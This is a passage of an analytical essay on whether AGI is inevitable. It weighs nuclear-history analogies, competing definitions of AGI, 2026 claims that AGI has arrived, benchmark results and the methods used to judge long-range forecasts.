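Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, rejects the analogy. If AGI were comparable to fission, he argues, people would know what to expect and what to do, but "this isn't fission". He prefers a comparison with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity, knew why rockets flew and could calculate how much fuel they needed to reach the Moon. AI researchers have no comparable theory of general intelligence and don't know how far they have to go.

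He is right about Apollo, but the contrast with fission depends on the date. In 1937 nobody had a theory of fission, because nobody knew it happened. Meitner and Frisch explained it within days of hearing about the barium, and Bohr and John Wheeler published a detailed theory in September 1939. From then on, researchers could measure k and see how close it was to 1. If Evans is right, AGI resembles atomic energy before 1938. Brains prove that matter can be intelligent, much as radium proved that atoms contain energy, but no one has found a quantity like k that would show when a machine was about to reach AGI.

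Evans's objection is a strong one against using fission to predict a date. Fermi's reactor came less than four years after his estimate of ten per cent, but he already knew about fission when he gave that estimate. Counting from Soddy's first warnings in 1903, the wait was almost forty years. The objection is much weaker against Chivers, who needs only the premise that the experts are uncertain, which Evans accepts.

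Part of his case is also out of date. He wrote in 2024 that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on the same chart and extend the line to where they meet. METR's time horizons now compare models with skilled people on software tasks, although no particular task length would mark the arrival of AGI.

Evans predicts that AGI "will happen anyway" on a scale of decades, because models will become more efficient, chips will be everywhere, and nobody can ban mathematics. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a garage from household materials. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his view that the software might never become AGI. It makes more sense as a conditional claim that if AGI is possible by this route, a ban can only delay it. Even then, it depends on costs continuing to fall, and the history of the bomb doesn't support that assumption because uranium-235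 never became a household material.

### Chain reactions and self-improvement

Yudkowsky has also used the chain reaction as a model of AI that improves itself. Suppose that each improvement an AI system makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, the process stops after an average total of two improvements, including the first. If k stays above 1, the improvements multiply until something limits them. A small change in the system could therefore have an enormous effect if it moved k from just below 1 to just above it, as happened when Fermi's team added the last layers of uranium and graphite.

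The model explains how progress could speed up suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. It does not show that k is above 1 for any AI system or would stay there. Physicists could count neutrons, which are all alike, but software improvements differ in size and may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The model is also more relevant to how quickly superintelligence might follow AGI than to whether people will build AGI.

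### The spread of nuclear weapons

Borretti uses nuclear history to argue against the inevitability of superintelligence. He writes that when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted nuclear weapons, it would have been much easier to call their spread inevitable than it is to call superintelligence inevitable now. Many people expected the weapons to spread, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. By then only six countries had tested a nuclear device, though Israel had probably built weapons without announcing it. There are nine nuclear powers today.

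The forecast failed partly because governments acted on it. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. The United States promised to defend many allies that might otherwise have built weapons. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. This is good evidence that governments can keep a dangerous technology from spreading as far as experts expect, even when many countries could afford it.

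The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have prevented the first bomb. The treaty's supporters could count nine nuclear powers instead of twenty as a success, but a single builder would defeat a ban on AGI. Uranium-235 and plutonium are also difficult to make, and inspectors can measure them, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it.

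Borretti also treats the centralisation of AI as evidence that it is not inevitable. The bomb was even more centralised in 1945, when the United States had the only factories and finished weapons, and most of the scientists who knew how to build them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and Britain, France and China had tested theirs by 1964.

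## Whether claims of inevitability are subjective or unclear

Both sides can cite examples from the history of fission, but that history has not settled their dispute. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is best understood as a subjective, philosophical disagreement about the course of history rather than about the technology. If they are right, someone who calls AGI inevitable is mainly expressing a general outlook on history.

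The claim that AGI is inevitable could be subjective, too vague to assess, or both, but these are separate complaints. "Coffee tastes better than tea" is subjective, but its meaning is clear. "There will be a big earthquake soon" is about the world, but nobody can check it until the speaker gives a size, a place and a date.

### Three questions about history and technology

Fisher and Severini identify three questions that anyone who forecasts AI's long-term effects has to answer, if only by assumption:

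1. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it?
2. How far ahead is it sensible to predict technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

They hold that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". That is also true of nearly every forecast. Nobody can prove that next July in Oslo will be warmer than next January, but we don't treat that as a matter of outlook. Whether the answers are subjective depends on whether evidence should change a reasonable person's mind about them.

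Brains are evidence, though not proof, that non-biological intelligence is possible. Recognising it is a separate problem. Fisher and Severini call intelligence an abstract concept "beholden to the subjective beliefs of the observer". They refer to the frame problem of how a system can tell what is relevant to a situation without checking an endless list of facts. For example, a robot that fetches a cup of tea has to realise that the tea moves with the cup and that the colour of the walls doesn't matter.

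People can test whether a machine can do this, although tests can mislead. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious movements. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed this in 1907 by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, which Hans then failed. The experiment settled what Hans could do, but if everyone agreed about what a system could do, no experiment could settle whether to call it intelligent, because that depends on what people mean by the word.

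Evidence about how far ahead to predict comes from forecasters' records. Fisher and Severini report a small piece of this evidence, Modis's failed forecast of internet use. The evidence is thin for long periods, because it takes fifty years to check a fifty-year forecast. How far ahead to predict also depends partly on purpose. A finance minister may care only about the next five years, while the designer of a nuclear waste store has to think about thousands. Neither is mistaken, but their different needs don't make it subjective whether AGI will exist in 2050.

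Fisher and Severini themselves cite measurements of falling research productivity, which would be irrelevant if no evidence bore on the shape of growth. Suppose one person is 90 per cent confident that AI progress will continue until it reaches AGI, and another is 30 per cent confident. Both then see five years of results that are three times as likely if progress will continue that far as if it won't. Under Bayes's rule, each person's odds triple. The optimist's odds go from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96 per cent, and the pessimist's from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56 per cent. Another five years of equally strong evidence would take them to about 99 and 79 per cent, narrowing the gap between them from 60 points to about 20.

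This works only if they agree on how strong the evidence is. Modis could say that an S-curve and an exponential predict almost the same early growth, so the results are no more likely on one view than on the other and give him no reason to change his mind. Fisher and Severini are right that disagreements about which model of history to use can persist despite a great deal of data, but ten years of heavy spending with no improvement would count against Kurzweil on anyone's model.

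Fisher and Severini also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own worries to being "mildly depressed". Temperament may explain why people hold a belief, but it doesn't determine whether the belief is true.

### Rival definitions of AGI

The vagueness is a more serious problem. Lindsay (2025) complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, but he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas, so someone who expects AI to match most office workers by 2035 could agree with him.

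Older definitions often included physical skills, which most newer ones leave out. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Minsky's 1970 prediction covered reading Shakespeare, greasing a car and having a fight. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee.

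*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. A system at the "emerging" level is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, while one at the "competent" level is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most of them. The paper placed ChatGPT at the emerging level.

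Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks a system needs only generality to count as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Agüera y Arcas's view that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. They could attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

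Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent. The choice to weight the abilities equally affects how close a system seems to AGI. A system that was perfect at nine abilities but could store no new long-term memories would score 90 per cent, yet an employer might find it useless for any job that involves learning from past mistakes.

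ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that tests AI systems, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| Definition | What it requires | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, including ones outside its direct training | Met, in his view since the early language models |
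| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | The level of a median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Arguable, and nobody has tested the full range |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Doubtful |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | GPT-5 was little more than halfway there in 2025 |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not shown |
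| Lindsay | One system better than people in every cognitive area | Not met |

This report's working definition of AGI is closest to the "competent" level. It doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be or which people the system has to match. Two readers could therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even if both knew exactly what it could do.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived.

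Huang had also said so in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. This test is much narrower than most definitions of AGI. A company can also reach a high valuation because investors are excited, and people without general expertise have founded successful ones.

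The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied to Huang's September post that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang does have one, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That incentive is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

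AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) agreed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or test. It listed Astra's results on many existing tests, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The lower score is hard to reconcile with a claim that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

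In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. But its score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 per cent when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

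ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed with the simpler harness, which also treats all companies' models alike. But human players don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the other harness is arguably the closer comparison with people. "As efficiently as a human" is ambiguous too. Astra used moves more efficiently than people, but the 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Counting training data would make the comparison worse for Astra. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

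Marcus's own standard is open to criticism. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus acknowledges in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that only exceptional people could do some of them. Forrester objects that such tasks move the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. This objection is fair, because if AGI means matching people, it shouldn't require abilities that almost nobody has.

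The same problem affects Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He complains that many people credit AI alone with the proof, as Euronews did in its headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). He is right that Alpöge's guidance was essential, but he adds that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a human mathematician. Mathematicians all have general intelligence, and nearly all who have tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis alone have failed. Claude's need for help therefore doesn't show that it falls short of AGI, although the proof doesn't show that Claude has reached AGI either.

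Needing help counts more heavily against superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk did not name a model or give specific evidence when he posted that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first. That is a fair point about learning speed, but a superintelligence should not struggle with something most adults can do.

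Wang argued that the hardest problems in nearly every major field are easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, so raw intelligence no longer holds AI back. This assumes that a problem is about equally difficult for every mind. Business Today's *Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* illustrates the assumption by quoting his comparison with the bomb. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. It also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI, and that mathematicians were still examining it. If that proof is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI.

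Agreeing on a definition would end some of these disputes, but not all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. This disagreement is about what AI can do, and people could investigate it by giving the models unfamiliar work.

### When AGI would stop being hypothetical

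"Hypothetical" is no clearer than "inevitable", though it sounds more cautious. Someone who calls AGI hypothetical may mean that nobody has built it, or that nobody knows whether it can be built. Live Science used the word in reporting OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had begun, while Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI has existed for years. They could disagree about whether AGI is hypothetical even if they agreed about everything Astra can do.

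Physicists handled this problem better with the Higgs boson, a particle that was hypothetical from 1964 until 2012. By convention, they could claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong no more than about once in 3.5 million attempts. Two experiments passed that threshold in July 2012, and physicists stopped calling the particle hypothetical. They could do this because they knew from the theory what to look for.

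ARC-AGI-3 was at best a partial test of this kind. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, who helped develop it, says that people could be very confident AGI did not exist as long as the benchmark remained unsolved, but that solving it would not prove that AGI did exist. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78 per cent in July 2026 to 100 per cent in November. Models from Google and Anthropic scored over 97 per cent. These scores appear to come from the harness that preserves reasoning, because the same list gives GPT-6 99.95 per cent. On that harness, the benchmark can no longer rule out AGI for the best models.

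ARC Prize plans harder tests, and some people will see this as moving the goalposts. A new test is legitimate if it measures something the definition always required. For example, ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, but people also learn skills in situations that have neither. If critics answer every success with a requirement no one had mentioned before, however, AGI will remain hypothetical whatever the machines do. Evans quotes an old joke that "AI" is whatever doesn't work yet, and suggests that people may one day dismiss a very capable model as just software, not AGI.

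He also warns against the opposite trick of defining AGI into existence. The medieval philosopher Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and that a being who exists is greater than one who doesn't, so God must exist. Similarly, someone who defines AGI as whatever AI eventually becomes makes AGI certain to arrive if AI development continues, but learns nothing about what machines will be able to do.

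### What the probability of a single event means

Even with a clear definition of AGI, a 60 per cent chance that it will exist by 2050 may seem meaningless. A one-in-six chance of rolling a six describes what happens over many rolls, but AGI can be first invented only once. Forecasters can look at how often similar things have happened, but they have to decide what counts as similar. AGI belongs both among the technologies that leading scientists thought possible and among the things that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too soon, and these two groups have different success rates.

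The usual alternative is to treat the probability as a credence, a person's degree of belief. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if AGI exists by the end of 2050. Someone who thinks 60p is a fair price for it has a credence of 60 per cent. If they would also pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if AGI does not exist by then, they would spend £1.20 on two tickets that are certain to pay £1 in total. Their credences are inconsistent, because the two have to add up to 100 per cent to avoid a guaranteed loss.

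Someone who gives a claim a 5 per cent chance of being true and a 95 per cent chance of being false is as consistent as someone who gives it 60 and 40. To find out who is better informed, we have to compare their forecasts with what happens. A common way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

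Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting their real credence. If a forecaster's real credence is q and they announce p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Someone who is 70 per cent confident expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70 per cent, but 0.30 if they say 100 per cent.

Forecasts can be tested against outcomes even when the events are unrelated. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, such as elections, mergers and rocket launches, about seventy should happen. If only forty do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Credences are personal in that two people can reasonably hold different ones, but outcomes can still show that one person's are worse.

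Musk's AI forecasts are much easier to check than the claim that "AGI is inevitable" because they have deadlines. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as the same prediction with a later date, and says he offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars but got no reply. The second prediction differs slightly from the first, since it covers only digital work but sets a higher standard.

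Probably no one alive in 2026 has a track record of fifty-year forecasts about AI. People can judge someone who gives a probability for 2100 only by their shorter-range forecasts, and skill at predicting the next three years may not extend to the next seventy. This is an equally good reason to distrust precise long-range probabilities and claims of certainty.

### Why the past looks inevitable

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the background, while each of the other groups also read that one of four possible outcomes had happened. Most of these reports were false. All the groups then estimated the probability of each outcome.

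People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the average rose from about 21 per cent among people who did not know the outcome to 38 per cent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. He called this tendency "creeping determinism".

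Hindsight bias weakens arguments that AGI is inevitable when they rely on how inevitable earlier inventions seem. Readers who know that Fermi built a reactor in 1942 will find it hard to imagine how uncertain this was in 1938. They may also forget how surprising the success of language models was. Some outcomes really were likely, so the bias does not show that those inventions were avoidable, but it is a reason to judge their likelihood from earlier forecasts and documents as far as possible.

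In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow described a different inconsistency among experts. They asked specialists about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. For successive dates in the crisis, the specialists judged how likely a peaceful end had become and how likely some more violent end still was. These two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent on every date.

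When the specialists judged all the violent endings together, their probabilities for peace and for a violent ending added up to only slightly more than 100 per cent. When they judged six kinds of violent ending separately, such as conflicts inside or outside the Caribbean, and Tetlock and Lebow added up the answers, the totals were well above 100 per cent. Considering each possibility in detail made a violent ending seem more likely than was consistent with the specialists' own estimates of the chance of peace.

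For example, a specialist might think that peace was 75 per cent likely on a certain date, then give each of six violent endings a 10 per cent chance. These probabilities add up to 135 per cent. Neither estimate is necessarily accurate. The specialist may have overlooked ways war could have started, or may have found each one too plausible after imagining it in detail.

Both errors can affect forecasts about AGI. Someone who thinks only of the general trend may overlook the many things that could interrupt it. A long list of possible obstacles, like the ten steps that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied together, can make failure seem too likely, because each obstacle gets separate attention. A detailed story about how AGI will arrive can make success seem too likely. Forecasters can check their estimates by judging the chance that AGI arrives by a given date and, on another day, the chance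 that it doesn't, then seeing whether the two add up to 100 per cent.

### Current forecasts and their conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expect it by 2047.

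Headlines can easily omit these conditions. The experts gave a median year of 2050 only for the case in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80 per cent chance of that case by 50 per cent gives a probability of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, rather than 50 per cent. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The 20 per cent chance of no agreement before 2100 also shows that the typical expert on this panel does not regard AGI by then as inevitable.

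*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes a larger AI Impacts survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts told them to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore leave out some events that could stop AGI, and probabilities that account for those events would have to be lower.

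The wording of the questions greatly affected the forecasts. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Researchers also tended to give later dates when asked for the probability of success by a given year than when asked for the year by which success would reach a given probability.

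The researchers' forecasts also changed quickly. A year earlier, the corresponding 50 per cent dates had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so the change may well be a reasonable response to evidence. But it shows that the 2023 dates should not be treated as settled, especially after three more years of rapid progress.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions about AGI. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversational test, do well on a language test and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn a difficult Atari game. The median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must also pass a harder conversational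 test and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None stated | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | None stated | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
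| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they are forecasts of different events. The participants also differ. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so. Experts, by contrast, may expect AGI too late. The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is limited because models often improve faster on benchmarks than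 at real work.

Evans is sceptical about all such surveys. He compares them to asking a representative sample of theologians about the nature of God, or to bundling bad mortgages together and calling the result safe. He is right that averaging opinions cannot create certainty, but it can reduce error, and a median of 50 per cent already expresses uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters give 20 and 80 per cent. Whatever happens, one has a Brier score of 0.04 and the other 0.64, for an average of 0.34. The average of their forecasts, 50 per cent, scores 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean less error. Averaging helps much less if everyone shares the same mistake, which is Evans's real concern about a field that has no theory of general intelligence.

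### Rewriting "AGI is inevitable"

People can avoid most of this confusion by stating a definition, a date, any conditions, a probability and a judge. For example, someone who believes that AGI is inevitable might claim:

> There is at least a 90 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2050, one AI system will perform as well as the median experienced professional in at least 45 of 50 desk-based occupations, provided that no war, disaster or legal ban halts large-scale AI training for more than five years in total. A panel that both sides choose in 2027 will pick the occupations at random, set the tasks and decide by majority vote.

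The numbers are arbitrary, but each part of the claim prevents a particular dispute. "Desk-based" avoids the arguments about coffee and model cars. Choosing the occupations at random makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test. The claim refers to one system because companies have several, and it is easy to credit one with another's achievements. For example, AGI Society notes that OpenAI attributed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, to an internal model more capable than Astra. That solution should not count as evidence of what Astra can do.

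The panel has to exist beforehand because both sides would later have reasons to reinterpret the definition. A chip maker profits if people believe AGI has arrived, while a critic who has denied it for years has a reputation to protect. The Forecasting Research Institute solves this problem by making its panel's future opinion part of the question, though the panel's understanding of AGI could change over seventy years.

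If a long ban stops AI training, the claim is void and neither side wins. Someone who makes the claim but sees a 25 per cent chance of such a ban could put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 as low as about 68 per cent. A person who says only that AGI is inevitable could mean 90 per cent without a ban or 68 per cent overall, or could mean that no ban will ever happen.

By design, the rewritten claim does not cover whether people could prevent AGI. That would need a separate statement, such as "a treaty in force by 2030 would lower the probability by less than ten percentage points". Nobody could score that statement directly, because people will see what happens either with a treaty or without one, but not both. They would have to judge it from evidence about enforcement, costs and how governments behave.

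Someone who believes only that AGI will arrive eventually can make that belief testable by assigning probabilities to several dates. For example, they might give AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, 60 per cent by 2050 and 85 per cent by 2100. If 2035 ends without AGI and they have no other new evidence, they should lower the probability for 2050 to (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 43 per cent, and the probability for 2100 to about 79 per cent. If they keep moving the dates back and never lower the probabilities, they have abandoned their original forecast.

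## How each attitude affects decisions

A forecast about AGI can affect whether it comes true, because the people who hear it include those who decide whether to build AGI. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a forecast that makes itself come true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

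Fisher and Severini think belief in AGI could work the same way. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### How an expectation confirms itself

The earlier example of two rivals shows how this could happen. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, pausing was worth 0 if the rival paused and −30 if it built, while building was worth −10 if the rival paused and −20 if it built. Suppose one side thinks its rival will build with probability q. Pausing is then worth −30q, and building is worth −10(1 − q) − 20q, or −10 − 10q, so building is better whenever q is more than one half.

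If each side sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will build, pausing is worth −12 and building −14, so both pause. If each sees a 60 per cent chance, pausing is worth −18 and building −16, so both build. In both cases, each side correctly predicts what the other will probably do. Only the estimates differ between the two cases; the technology, the danger and the prize are the same. An executive who tells the world that somebody is certain to build AGI may therefore make it more likely, by pushing other people's estimates above 50 per cent.

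The effect has limits. At a risk of 5 per cent, building was better whatever the rival did, so expectations made no difference. Belief can also lead people to try to build a technology, but they will fail if it isn't feasible. The Strategic Computing Initiative, the American military programme on Maas's list of abandoned projects, began in the 1980s and spent about a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, notes that the programme failed even by its own standards.

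### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is a better example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and forecast that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. No law of physics makes chips improve at this pace. From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would require and which problems engineers still had to solve. The roadmaps later became international, and the last one appeared in 2016.

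A company that made chip-making machines could use the industry's schedule to plan for the same year as its customers. A chip maker that missed the date could expect to lose sales to a rival that met it. Each company had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to do so. This helps explain why companies were willing to pay for the eighteenfold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues found.

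Chip makers also expected clock speeds to keep rising, but physical limits prevented this. Chips overheated, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 processor.

AGI is harder to use as a target than Moore's law. Engineers can count transistors, and suppliers could work out what the next doubling required of them. Nobody can write a similar schedule for AGI without an agreed definition or a theory of how to build it. Belief in AGI can still attract money and people, but it gives those people much less guidance about what to do.

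### Money, talent and two essays

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes the way predictions of AGI attract money and people as a "manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AGI research because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI research lose funds and staff. This shift in resources then makes the future more like the one predicted.

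O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, adds that forecasts of AGI in five to twenty years have kept slipping since the mid-twentieth century. Such dates are near enough to justify investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. This describes the field's first decades reasonably well, but it fits recent forecasts badly. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's date for a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task became thirteen years earlier. If the forecast had simply been slipping, the date would have become a year later.

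Belief that AGI is coming can also influence decisions outside AI. The AI Now Institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use. He argued that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AI has a better chance. His argument works only if AGI arrives in time, finds a solution that people lack, and persuades governments to adopt it. The last step would require some of the cooperation that he thinks people can't achieve.

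Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how the leaders of AI companies present AGI to the public. The evidence is two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times longer. Barkett identifies four techniques that both men use:

- They distance themselves from prophecy or hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to imagine AI doubling the human lifespan.
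- They present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, followed by "the path to the Intelligence Age".
- They admit that there are risks, but the admission does not change their conclusions.
- They make their companies seem indispensable without mentioning profits or investors.

Barkett argues that the first technique isn't just ordinary caution, because a real qualification would narrow the claims that come after it, and Amodei's predictions would be the same without his introduction. Because two competitors with different personalities wrote so similarly, Barkett infers that their companies' position pushes them towards this kind of story.

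The reading captures the tone well but is weaker on inevitability. Altman writes that compute, energy and "human will" pave the path, so the outcome depends partly on what people choose. Amodei comes closest to calling something inevitable when he discusses democracy and the rule of law, and even there he hedges, writing "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Neither quotation shows that its author thinks AGI can't be prevented.

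Barkett also argues that these essays leave no room for a future in which AI develops at a different pace. But in September 2026 Amodei, still in the same job, published an essay asking for a different pace, so any pressure a company's position puts on its leader to tell a certain story isn't very strong. Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the resemblance. The analysis doesn't cover how readers reacted, so it can't show that the essays persuaded anyone. Barkett does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI.

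### The Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looks for the same idea among legislators. In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies' success in AI promotes American values.

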